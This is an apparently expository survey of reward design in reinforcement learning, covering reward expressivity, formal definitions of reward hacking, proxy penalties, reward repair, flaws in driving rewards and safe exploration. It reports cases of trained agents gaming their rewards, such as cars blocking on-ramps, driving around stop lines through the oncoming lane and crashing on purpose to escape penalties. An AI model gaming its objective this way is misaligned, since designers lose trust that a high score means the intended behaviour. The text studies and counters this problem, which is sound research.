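Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, define a task as a set of acceptable policies and ask whether some reward gives all of them higher returns than every other policy. They prove that for some tasks, no Markov reward does this. Their main example has only two states and two actions.

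Suppose a patrol robot moves back and forth between two rooms for ever, starting in room 1, and shows either a red or a blue light in each. The designer wants one room red and the other blue, and doesn't mind which is which. Let R₁ and B₁ be the rewards for red and blue in room 1, and R₂ and B₂ those in room 2. Apart from a common factor, the four policies have these returns:

| Room 1 | Room 2 | Acceptable? | Return |
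|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Blue | Yes | R₁ + γB₂ |
| Blue | Red | Yes | B₁ + γR₂ |
| Red | Red | No | R₁ + γR₂ |
| Blue | Blue | No | B₁ + γB₂ |

The two acceptable returns and the two unacceptable returns have the same sum, R₁ + B₁ + γ(R₂ + B₂). If both acceptable policies earned more than both unacceptable ones, the acceptable returns would have the larger sum, so no choice of rewards or discount factor works. The task breaks the fifth axiom because blue is the better choice in room 2 after red in room 1, but the worse one after blue.

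Adding memory fixes this. If the state includes the colour of the last light, the designer can reward each change of colour. Two other options are a reward machine, which is a small automaton that sets the reward based on what has happened so far, and linear temporal logic, a language for statements such as "this eventually happens". But *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also gives policy orderings that Markov rewards can express and temporal logic can't, so neither can replace the other.

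Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and this happened more often when the acceptable policies differed more from each other. Their algorithm finds a suitable reward, or establishes that none exists, in polynomial time, but its input is a list of policies that can be enormous. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, which can be a problem for a robot that has to work in buildings its designer has never seen.

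In navigation, a designer can often avoid these limits by adding memory to the state. Writing down the right reward is usually harder, even when one exists.

### Why almost every proxy is hackable

A designer writes a proxy reward, which may differ from the true reward that would express what they want. Their numerical values are a poor basis for comparing the two. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, argue that a reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and that two reward functions mean the same thing if they rank policies in the same order.

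*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a proxy reward and a true reward as hackable if there are two policies such that one has the higher proxy return and the other has the higher true return. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, and improving the proxy return can never lower the true return.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 under the true reward. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more together. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot must either always clean or always skip each room, but becomes hackable if the robot can randomise. Cleaning only the attic, half the time, then earns 0.5 under both rewards, while always cleaning only the kitchen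 earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward.

The general result follows from a simple property of expected return. Let N_π(s,a) be the expected number of times that policy π takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. Instead of adding up rewards step by step, we can multiply each reward by its visit count:

J(π) = Σ_s Σ_a R(s,a) N_π(s,a)

The environment and the policy determine the counts, and the reward only supplies the weights. The return is therefore linear in the counts.

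Now treat the counts as coordinates, so that each policy is a point and each reward is an arrow showing the direction in which the return rises fastest. Scale both arrows to length 1, which doesn't affect the ordering, and let θ be the angle between the true reward R and the proxy R̃. A small move in the direction R̃ − R changes the proxy return in proportion to 1 − cos θ and the true return in proportion to −(1 − cos θ). Unless θ is zero, the proxy return rises and the true return falls. Stochastic policies make such a move possible, because a designer or a training algorithm can adjust every action probability slightly. (The counts have to be consistent with each other, since a robot can't leave a room more often than it enters, so only the parts of the arrows along feasible directions matter.)

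Two rewards are therefore unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same return. Skalse and colleagues prove this for the set of all stochastic policies, and for any smaller set in which every policy can be adjusted slightly in any direction without leaving the set. The same limit therefore applies when considering only policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic.

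For a finite set of policies, such as the deterministic ones, a non-trivial unhackable proxy with a different ordering does exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original theorem, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. It also defines a matching fault in world models, where the model and reality rank two policies in opposite orders, and proves that this fault is just as hard to avoid when the set of policies is large. For finite sets, the guarantee for rewards does not extend to world models.

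The delivery robot shows how little it takes to make a reward hackable. Suppose a fall truly costs 50, but the designer sets the penalty at 20. With only the short and long routes, the error is harmless without discounting. Both rewards favour the long route, and every mixture of the two routes falls in the same order. Now add a middle route with two steps and a 4% risk:

| Policy | True return (penalty 50) | Proxy return (penalty 20) |
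|---|---|---|
| Long route | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Short route 30% of the time, long route 70% | 5.8 | 6.7 |
| Middle route | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| Short route | 3.0 | 6.0 |

The three routes still rank in the same order under both rewards, but the order of the mixture and the middle route is reversed, so the proxy is hackable.

### Is this definition too strict?

The hackability does no harm in this example, because both rewards make the long route the best choice and successful training would find it. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and add that a hackable proxy does not always lead to hacking. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) similarly notes that we can't tell whether the policy a proxy produces is beneficial or harmful just from knowing that the proxy is hackable.

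The theorem still means that a designer who simplifies a reward can't assume every improvement in its score will be harmless regardless of which policies training passes through. Skalse and colleagues therefore recommend using learned rewards to produce a policy in a controlled setting, then validating that policy before deployment.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a base policy, such as typical human driving, to separate reasonable proxies from unreasonable ones. A reward counts as a proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is positive over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

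In one test case, a few autonomous cars help regulate traffic on a simulated motorway. The true reward penalises total commuting time, and the proxy reward is average speed. In ordinary driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commuting time. But the policy trained on average speed made the autonomous cars block the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved freely while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so the correlation in their driving data did not reveal the problem.

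This suggests keeping the new policy close to the situations that the base policy visits. Let Δ̃ and Δ be the new policy's gains over the base policy in average proxy reward and average true reward, each in standard deviations under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

Δ ≥ [Δ̃ − √((1 − r²)χ²)] / r

Here χ² measures how much the two policies differ in the share of time they give to each state and action. It equals the average ratio of the new share to the old share over the new policy's visits, minus 1. The proof works by splitting the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and an error uncorrelated with it. The error averages out over the base policy's visits, but a new policy can spend more of its time in situations where the error is positive, and χ² limits how much more.

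Suppose r is 0.8, and the base policy spends half its time in situations where the proxy is one standard deviation above average and the other half where it is one below. A new policy that visits only the better half, in the same proportions, doubles its share of time there, so χ² is 1. The proxy rises by 1 standard deviation, and the true reward is guaranteed to rise by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations.

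The resulting method trains a policy with PPO on the proxy reward minus a penalty based on χ², which a second network estimates. The table compares it with the more usual penalty on differences between action probabilities. The scores are true rewards, and higher is better:

| Task | Base policy | Proxy without penalty | Penalty on actions (Kullback–Leibler) | Penalty on visits (χ²) | Trained on true reward |
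|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −11.2 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes on a grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Insulin dosing shows why penalising changes in a policy's actions may not be enough. The proxy reward prioritises saving money on insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step has almost the same action probabilities, but over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. A penalty on changes in the states the policy visits captures this shift.

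In the pandemic task, the policy did only slightly better than the base policy and far worse than one trained on the true reward, so staying close to a mediocre base policy can mean giving up much of the achievable reward. The scores also come from the best penalty strength for each method. A designer could find that strength, and the value of r in the formula, only by measuring the true reward.

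Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, objected that the guarantee is weak in the worst case. They train the policy against the least favourable of all true rewards that have the assumed correlation with the proxy. In the notation above, this gives the bound

Δ ≥ rΔ̃ − √((1 − r²)(χ² − Δ̃²))

In the example with r = 0.8, the guaranteed gain rises from 0.5 to 0.8, equal to the policy's actual gain. Liu and colleagues report better worst-case returns than the earlier method in all five test environments. But the bound still covers only policies that stay within the states and actions the base policy visits, and it still needs a value for r.

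### Repairing a reward with feedback

Another approach is to correct the proxy. Designers already do this by hand, watching what a trained policy does and editing the reward until the unwanted behaviour stops. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, automate the process. Their method keeps the designer's reward and adds a learned correction g:

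new reward = proxy reward + g(s,a,s′)

Each round begins by training a policy on the current reward. People then compare its runs with those of a reference policy and say which they prefer, and the method adjusts the correction g to fit their answers. Many corrections would fit, so the method favours small and specific ones. Where the original proxy matches people's preferences, the method keeps g close to zero. Where they differ, it lowers the reward of the rejected run and leaves the preferred run's reward unchanged, on the assumption that most faulty rewards score bad behaviour too highly. The method weakens these pressures over the rounds in case the assumption is wrong.

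Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on the four tasks in the table above. After two corrections, it beat every alternative, including learning a reward from preferences alone, in three tasks and tied with the best in the traffic task. By the end, it had matched or beaten every alternative in all four. It beat the reference policy each time, and kept its lead over the alternatives even when the reference policy was random. A penalty for departing from the base policy depends on that policy being good, but this method only needs a reference policy that provides an informative contrast.

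The method also guarantees that once the policy stops changing from one round to the next, it performs at least as well as the reference policy, provided that people's preferences contain no mistakes, reflect how far each run falls short of optimal behaviour, and cover every pair of runs. The proof establishes unhackability, as Skalse and colleagues define it, only between the final policy and the reference policy. In the experiments, a program generated the preferences from the true reward, with some noise, so the method remains untested with real people's judgements. In the insulin task, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse, which suggests that the reward still contained some exploitable errors.

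### A wrong reward or poor training?

A designer needs to know that a reward is at fault before repairing it. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026), a teaching tool for Q-learning, gives an example small enough to solve exactly. An agent starts in one corner of a five-by-five grid and receives a reward of 10 for reaching the opposite corner, eight moves away. Two pits, each four moves from the start, end the run. Any move that does not reach the goal or a pit gives a reward of −0.1, and the discount factor γ is 0.95. Entering a pit normally gives a reward of −10, but students can change this to any value P.

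The best routes to the goal and to a pit have these values:

Goal: −0.1(1 + γ + … + γ⁶) + 10γ⁷ = 6.38

Pit: −0.1(1 + γ + γ²) + Pγ³ = 0.857P − 0.285

The optimal policy walks to the goal when P is below 7.774 and into a pit when P is above it. Without discounting, the threshold would be 9.6.

With P = 5, the pit is worth about 4.0, so the goal is still the better choice. Yet in all ten of Jueng's training runs, the agent learned to walk into a pit. The pit is closer and ends the episode, so the agent kept falling in before it found the goal. The agent was failing to maximise its reward, though Jueng at first mistook this for reward hacking. With enough exploration, Q-learning would find the goal.

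With P = 20, the pit is worth 16.86, and the agent again learned to walk into it in all ten runs. This time the policy was optimal, so more training would only make the agent walk into the pit more reliably, and the designer has to change the reward to prevent it.

The two formal definitions give different results for these cases. Suppose the true pit reward is still −10 and the base policy always walks to the goal. By the definition of Laidlaw and colleagues, the proxy is hackable at P = 20 but not at P = 5, where its optimal policy still reaches the goal. By the stricter definition, it is hackable in both cases. Even at P = 5, falling into a pit has a higher value under the proxy (4.0) than bumping into a wall for ever (−2), while under the true reward the pit has a value of −8.9. Correlation can fail as a warning sign here because the base policy never enters a pit, so the proxy and the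 true reward agree perfectly on everything it visits at both values of P.

Nobody can compute the optimal policy for a realistic driving or planning problem, but as a partial check, the designer can score an example of the desired behaviour with the written reward and compare it with the trained agent's score. At P = 5, walking to the goal scores 6.38 and the agent scores 4.0, which proves that training failed to find a better policy. At P = 20, the agent scores 16.86 against 6.38, so the written reward favours the behaviour that the designer dislikes.

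A reward can be flawed even when the desired behaviour scores highly, because some undesirable policy that training hasn't found may score higher still. If an agent were too poorly trained to find the pit, for example, even a pit reward of 20 would look harmless. In experiments that Skalse and colleagues cite, the true reward at first rose along with the proxy, then suddenly collapsed as optimisation continued.

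## What goes wrong with the rewards written for driving?

To check a written reward, a designer needs some idea of the true one. The rules of Go supply it, but nobody has written down a true reward for driving. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, explain why writing one is hard. Many attributes of a drive matter, including progress, travel time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel use and the passengers' comfort. A drive also affects pedestrians, residents, regulators and the manufacturer, among others, and their interests differ from place to place. Knox and colleagues found no research on how to measure how well a reward reflects those interests. Much of a drive's value becomes clear only at the end, which tempts designers to add rewards along the way.

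Even progress is hard to score. Suppose the reward is the fraction of the route that the car covers. A taxi service that always drops its passengers halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest in advance, although most passengers would prefer the second. A reward must also combine attributes measured in different units. Breaking the law, for example, can mean losing money or spending time in court or prison. Knox and colleagues suggest converting everything into money, as governments do for some risks. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation set the value of a statistical life, which it uses to price small changes in the risk of death, at $11.6 million.

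### Eight checks on published rewards

Knox and colleagues devised eight checks for faults in a reward and applied them to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. They examined ten of the publications in detail, mostly by writing to the authors. A reward that fails one of the first four checks in the table has a fault, while failing one of the last four is only a warning.

| Check | What the designer looks for | Finding or example |
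|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for a way of driving instead of an outcome | 13 of 19 publications clearly used shaping |
| Preference order | Two drives that people and the reward rank differently | 7 of 9 rewards score a crash above staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | The crash rate at which driving and staying parked score the same | None of 9 rewards sets a stricter standard than the estimated crash rate of drunk 16- and 17-year-olds |
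| Loopholes | Bad habits that the reward encourages | A racing car that always tried to stay in the middle of the track |
| Missing attributes | Outcomes that the reward ignores | Example: passenger comfort |
| Redundant attributes | Outcomes that the reward counts twice | Example: repair costs, if collisions already carry a penalty |
| Trial-and-error design | Changes to the reward that only serve to make training work | All 8 publications whose authors described their process |
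| Incomplete description | Missing details, such as the discount factor or time limit | 9 of the 10 publications examined in detail |

The shaping rewards included bonuses for overtaking and penalties for changing lanes or leaving the lane's centre. Overtaking, staying in lane and keeping to its centre usually go with good driving, but rewarding any of these behaviours can discourage it. A penalty for changing lanes, for instance, discourages a car from moving away from a driver who is swerving. Eight of the ten publications examined in detail used shaping, and none separated it from the true reward or discussed whether it could change the best policy.

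For the preference check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway along its route with a car that stays parked. The reward published with CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator, gives 1 point for each metre of progress. On a one-kilometre route, the car that crashes scores 501 and the parked car scores 0.

These rewards date from 2017 to 2020, and one was for a racing video game, where crashes matter less. But Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found similar weaknesses in a set of papers that included newer ones. Most of the reward functions they reviewed added up terms for safety, progress and comfort, with no way to decide which should take priority when they conflicted.

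### How many crashes does a reward tolerate?

The two rewards that rank the parked car above the crash still tolerate a great deal of crashing. One comes from a 2018 study by Isele and colleagues, in which a car learns to cross a junction. It gives −0.01 for each step of 0.2 seconds, −10 for a collision and +1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assume a path of 20 metres, a crossing time of 4 seconds and a time limit of 20 seconds. Without discounting, the returns are:

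Success: 20 × (−0.01) + 1 = 0.8

Crash halfway: 10 × (−0.01) − 10 = −10.1

Staying parked: 100 × (−0.01) = −1

If a fraction p of the attempts succeed and the rest end in a crash, driving and staying parked score the same when

0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1

This gives p = 0.835, or about five successful crossings per crash. A successful crossing covers 20 metres and a crash 10, so the car travels about 110 metres per collision. Any policy that crashes less often than this scores better than one that doesn't drive. The other reward has a threshold of about one kilometre per collision. By the review's estimate, drunk teenage drivers in the United States crash about 2,000 times less often than that.

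The threshold also depends on details that seem to have little to do with safety, such as the time limit. At junctions with blocked views, the 2018 study allowed 60 seconds instead of 20. Staying parked would then score −3, and this larger penalty for waiting would lower the threshold to 47 metres per collision. To raise the threshold to the 829,000 km that American drivers average between police-reported crashes, the designer would have to increase the collision penalty from 10 to about 75 million.

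With a penalty that large, the car could learn never to move, because an untrained policy crashes in most of its attempts. Knox and colleagues reply that a designer can start with a better policy, or start with a small collision weight and raise it to its true value as the policy improves. Both methods adapt the training without changing the true reward.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

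Shaping is popular because an untrained policy learns almost nothing from a reward that arrives only at the destination. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) surveys about 100 studies that used CARLA and lists such sparse rewards among the field's persistent problems.

The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) give a small example of reward shaping that goes wrong. The reward for riding a bicycle is −1 for each step and 100 for reaching the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for each step towards the goal. A step forward now scores 2 and a step back scores −1, so riding back and forth forever scores better than arriving. In a 1998 experiment, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a learner for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise riding away from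 it. The learner rode in circles around the starting point.

The slides explain a remedy from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer assigns each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. If the bicycle's potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, then (without discounting) a step forward still earns 2, but a step back costs 4. Riding back and forth loses 2 per round trip, exactly as it did before shaping.

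The same cancellation happens over any run. After T steps, the discounted sum of the added rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential in between cancels, because it appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The starting state does not depend on the policy, so Φ(s₀) shifts every policy's return by the same amount. If the run never ends, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero, as long as γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. If the run can end, the usual remedy is to set Φ to zero in every final state (Bahrpeyma, 2026, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*). All policies then keep their order, so the shaped and original rewards are unhackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the original reward, any other kind of added reward can change the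 best policy in some environment.

The condition on final states matters for driving because a crash usually ends the run. CARLA's progress term has the right form, with the distance covered as the potential and no discounting, and so does a smaller term for gaining speed. But the car keeps the points from both terms when it crashes. If both potentials returned to zero at the end of the run, the crash on the one-kilometre route would score about −2 instead of 501, and crashing would be worse than staying parked. A successful drive would also lose its points for progress, so the designer would have to add a true reward for arriving.

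In tabular Q-learning, potential-based shaping has the same effect as starting the table's values at Φ(s) instead of zero, as long as the learner chooses actions by comparing their values within each state. The potential is therefore a first guess at the value function, and a bad guess can slow learning. Shaping also can't repair the original reward, so if that reward favours crashing, the shaped reward does too.

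### A self-play study from Tartu

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, a University of Tartu study from August 2026, traces individual driving faults back to the reward. The researchers trained policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they eventually hope to deploy one. The policy receives a reward of 0.25 for reaching a waypoint. The penalty for hitting another vehicle at v metres per second is C(1 + 0.1v), where C is a weight between 0 and 1. The penalty for hitting the edge of the road uses the same formula with a separate weight. Crossing a red stop line carries a penalty of up to 1, and each step of hard acceleration or braking carries one of up to 0.01. The policy also receives small rewards for keeping near a preferred position in its lane, pointing along the road and moving forwards. As in Gigaflow, the weights vary between drivers during training. For testing, the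 researchers set every weight to its maximum.

At 36 km/h and the maximum weight, the penalty for a collision equals the reward for eight waypoints. Waypoints are about five seconds apart, so driving scores better than staying parked if the car covers more than about 400 metres per collision. Yet the better of the two policies hit other vehicles about as rarely as Gigaflow. A reward's risk tolerance therefore does not predict how often a trained policy will crash. Even a small penalty is enough to deter collisions that a car can avoid by braking briefly, but the tolerance matters when avoiding a collision would sacrifice a lot of progress.

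The researchers trained two networks of about 600,000 parameters each, a tenth of the size of Gigaflow's. One is a transformer, and the other, "Deep Sets", summarises all nearby objects by keeping the largest value of each feature. Both did much worse than Gigaflow in CARLA. These are the results on one of three sets of routes:

| Measure | Deep Sets | Transformer | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score (out of 100) | 30 | 29 | 93 |
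| Share of route completed | 56% | 84% | 97% |
| Rate of collisions with vehicles | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Rate of red-light violations | 1.18 | 2.20 | 0.01 |
| Rate of stop-sign violations | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| Rate of leaving the road | 3.28 | 0.72 | 0.64 |

The researchers watched recordings of 110 red-light violations by the transformer policy. In about 84% of them, the car had already crossed the stop line when the light changed. The training reward did not penalise these cases, because it penalises a car only for touching the line while the light is red. CARLA also counts a violation if the car has not fully entered the junction when the light changes.

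The other 16% were reward hacking. In the training simulator, a stop line covers only the lane that enters the junction, so the car moved into the oncoming lane, drove around the end of the line and entered the junction on red without a penalty. Gigaflow hardly ever ran a red light, although as far as the researchers know, it modelled traffic lights and their penalty in much the same way. They don't know why the results differed.

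They also inspected 117 stop-sign violations. In 62% of them, the car had no other vehicle to give way to and drove on without stopping. In 24%, it stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it did not stop and created a dangerous situation. The researchers had deliberately left out a reward for stopping because their map doesn't distinguish stop signs from give-way signs, which are much more common in Tartu and require a car to stop only if another vehicle is coming.

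But the policy had not learned to give way properly either. In 63 test scenes, one car approached a junction on the main road and another on a side road with a stop line. They never collided, but in 59% of the scenes the car on the main road gave way. Hiding the stop line from the cars changed the outcome in only one scene. Copies of the policy had learned to share junctions without following the right of way, which human drivers would not expect. At pedestrian crossings, the car stopped for a waiting pedestrian 39% of the time, and when a pedestrian was already crossing, it drove across in front of them 15% of the time.

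The reward doesn't explain the whole gap to Gigaflow. For example, some cars got stuck facing an oncoming vehicle when both had braked and neither made room. The policies also depended on a training change unrelated to the reward. The simulator multiplied every steering command by a hidden factor between 0.9 and 1.1, which differed from car to car, and did the same for acceleration. Without this variation, the policies steered too much or too little in CARLA, where cars respond to the controls in a more complicated way, and made no meaningful progress.

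The researchers propose a penalty for driving through a junction while the light is red, which would close the loophole with the oncoming lane. They have no similar penalty for failing to give way, because they haven't found a general algorithm for deciding whether a car has given way. They suggest learning this from human driving instead.

### Crashing to avoid further penalties

A policy can also learn to end a run early if it brings only penalties. Fernandes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Vision Navigation for an Autonomous Vehicle Model Using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated model car to follow a track using its camera. At first, the reward consisted only of penalties, and the car learned to crash as quickly as possible. It received a small penalty at each step for being away from the lane's centre and a larger one for leaving the track, which also ended the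 run.

With the study's discount factor of 0.99, an average penalty of d per step adds up to 100d if the car drives for ever. If the penalty for leaving the track is 10, as in the final version, crashing at once gives a higher return than driving on whenever d is above 0.1. An untrained policy that wobbles around the lane can easily average a larger penalty than that.

Fernandes and colleagues solved the problem by adding a reward for speed, which also discouraged stopping in the middle of the lane. The new policy drove around a simplified track in five test runs without crashing. On the full track, with pedestrian crossings and parking spaces, training failed, and the researchers blame the extra lines in the camera image. They never ran the policy on the physical car.

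### Do rules, learned rewards or separate scores help?

A designer can specify a driving task with logical rules instead of balancing weighted terms. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) does this in a highway simulator. One formula is true when any of the four nearest vehicles ahead is too close, and a reward machine uses such formulas to set the reward. Such rules are easier to read than a set of weights, but their terms still need definitions. If "running a red light" means touching a red stop line, and the line covers only one lane, the rule has the same loophole as the Tartu reward.

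Rules can also be too vague to learn from. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) presents AutoSpec, a program that refines such rules. It works with tasks such as "reach region A, then region B, while staying out of region C". When a policy keeps failing at one stage, AutoSpec examines the recorded runs. It may remove parts of the target that no run reached, rule out areas where runs failed, add an intermediate goal, narrow the starting region or add a detour. In randomly generated grids of 100 rooms, this raised the success rate from about 20% to about 60%.

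Ambadkar and colleagues prove that any run that satisfies the refined rules also satisfies the original ones, so AutoSpec cannot make a task easier by weakening it. The original rules may still be wrong, however. AutoSpec also needs some successful runs to learn from, and it failed when combined with an algorithm that produced none for several stages. They tested it only on grids and a simulated robot arm, so its value for driving is unknown.

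Another option is to rank the objectives, with safety first. A strict ranking would keep the car parked, because every drive carries some risk. One system that Abouelazm and colleagues describe therefore gives each objective a threshold, which the designer has to tune by hand. To set the safety threshold, or a cost limit in a constrained MDP, the designer has to decide how much risk to accept. With a weighted reward, that decision is implicit in the weights.

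A designer can also learn the reward from human driving. One method, inverse reinforcement learning, looks for a reward under which the recorded driving would be optimal. Abouelazm and colleagues note that the method needs a lot of computation and varied data. Traditional versions learn only the weights, so people still have to choose the attributes. Careful drivers rarely crash, so recordings of their driving give little information about how large the collision penalty should be.

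Learned rewards are also hard to check. Potential-based shaping changes the reward but not the best policy, so many different rewards explain the same optimal behaviour, and one that looks strange step by step may still be good. Knox and colleagues see no way to evaluate a learned reward fully without already knowing the true one, though their checks can still expose some faults. A designer can score a crash and a parked car with a learned reward as easily as with a handwritten one.

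Reporting each attribute separately is the easiest remedy. The two Tartu policies had almost the same overall driving score, but the transformer completed much more of each route and hit vehicles far less often, while running nearly twice as many red lights. Someone choosing between the policies needs to know about these differences. Some training methods also keep the attributes separate and let the designer choose the weights afterwards, which helps when, for instance, fuel prices change. Knox and colleagues recommend reporting the true return alongside the shaped one, so that readers can tell whether bad driving comes from the reward or from poor training.

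Separate scores still cover only what somebody has decided to count. The training reward did not register any of the red lights that the Tartu policy passed by using the oncoming lane. CARLA counted them, but grouped them with the far more numerous cases in which the car had already crossed the line. The researchers could tell the two apart only by watching the recordings.

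## Can an agent explore without causing harm?

Even with a well-designed reward, a robot can't learn about an action it has never tried. If the delivery robot starts on the long route and always repeats what has worked, it never learns whether the short route is quicker or more dangerous. To find out, it has to explore, which means trying actions with uncertain and possibly harmful consequences.

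### Three ways to explore

The simplest way to explore is to act at random now and then. An "ε-greedy" learner usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, but with a small probability ε it picks one at random. This works well when rewards are frequent, but badly when a reward depends on many correct choices in a row. Suppose a robot has to choose left or right 20 times, and only one of the 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible sequences earns a reward. Until the first success, every estimate is zero, so the robot chooses at random. It needs about a million attempts on average to find the reward, and has a 37% chance of not finding it in the first 1,048,576.

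Optimism under uncertainty directs the search. The learner treats any action it doesn't yet know well as if it would bring the highest possible reward. The algorithm R-MAX does this with a large fixed bonus, unlike the shrinking bonus in tree search. Suppose a wrong choice in the chain ends the attempt at once, so the robot can tell which choice was wrong. An optimistic learner doesn't repeat a choice that it knows to be wrong, so every failed attempt reveals a new one. There are only 20 wrong choices, and the robot succeeds by its 21st attempt at the latest. Purely random exploration ignores this information and still needs about a million. (If the robot learned only at the end whether the whole sequence was right, even a systematic search would need half a million attempts on average.)

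In posterior sampling, or Thompson sampling, the robot keeps a probability for each environment it might be in. It draws one environment using these probabilities, follows the policy that would be optimal there, updates the probabilities and draws again. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) analyses a version in which the robot follows each policy for long enough to collect most of the discounted reward. If the robot knows that exactly one option is right at each point of the chain, it guesses wrong on about half of the 20 choices, so it needs 11 attempts on average.

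Optimism reduces the number of attempts a robot needs by making it try the actions it knows least about. In the chain, a wrong choice only wastes an attempt. If each wrong choice meant a fall down the stairs, the optimistic robot could fall 20 times.

### The price of discovering a danger

The delivery robot's short route carries a 10% risk of a fall on each run, but the robot isn't given this figure. After n runs, the chance that it has had at least one fall is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which first exceeds 95% at n = 29. Those 29 runs include 2.9 falls on average.

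A safer route does not reduce the number of falls to expect while discovering the risk. The robot needs 299 runs at a risk of 1% and 2,995 at 0.1%, but the expected number of falls is about three in both cases. The robot could stop after its first fall, but a single fall is weak evidence about the size of the risk. With a fall penalty of 50 and no discounting, the short route is better only if the risk is below 3.3%, and one fall is not enough to establish whether it is.

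### Regret assumes that mistakes are reversible

The usual measure of loss during learning is regret, the expected reward that a learner gives up by not following the best policy from the start. With the same penalty, the long route is worth 7 and the short one 3, so each trip on the short route adds 4 to the regret, and 29 trips add 116.

A good learner explores less and less often. Suppose the robot takes the short route only on trips 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, a pattern that Leike and colleagues use in an example. It does so 10 times in the first thousand trips, for a total regret of 40, and 20 times in the first million, for a total regret of 80. The average regret per trip falls towards zero, so researchers call the regret sublinear. Most theoretical guarantees for exploration take this form.

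But this calculation assumes that someone picks the robot up after each fall. If a fall destroys the robot, the reward from every later trip is also lost. With the same schedule, the robot has a 35% chance of surviving the first thousand trips, a 12% chance of surviving the first million, and no chance of surviving if it continues forever.

Standard guarantees exclude states that an agent cannot leave by assuming that the MDP is ergodic, meaning that some policy leads from any state to any other. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, object that most physical systems would break before they had explored much. For an MDP with S states and A actions, the worst-case regret after T steps grows at least in proportion to √(DSAT), where D, the diameter, is the longest average time that the best policy needs to get from one state to another. If even one state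 has no way out, D is infinite and the guarantee no longer limits regret.

A better algorithm can't remove this problem. Suppose a robot must choose between two doors that lock behind it. One leads to a reward of 1 at every step and the other to no reward, and the robot can't tell which is which. Whatever rule it uses, in at least one of the two possible arrangements it picks the wrong door with probability at least one half, so its expected regret grows by at least 0.5 per step forever.

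Leike and colleagues therefore explicitly assume recoverability. They compare a robot that has followed the worst possible policy until time t with one that has followed the best, and ask how much reward each can still collect by acting optimally from then on. The environment is recoverable if the difference shrinks to zero as t grows. They prove that posterior sampling has sublinear regret in recoverable environments, given some conditions on discounting. A constant discount factor makes recoverability hard to satisfy, because the robot always looks the same distance ahead, so the environment has to allow faster and faster recovery.

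### An agent that has to try everything

A weaker requirement, asymptotic optimality, is that the agent eventually act as well as possible from whatever situation it is then in. The agent can meet this requirement without avoiding traps, because once it is in one, all its actions are equally bad and therefore optimal.

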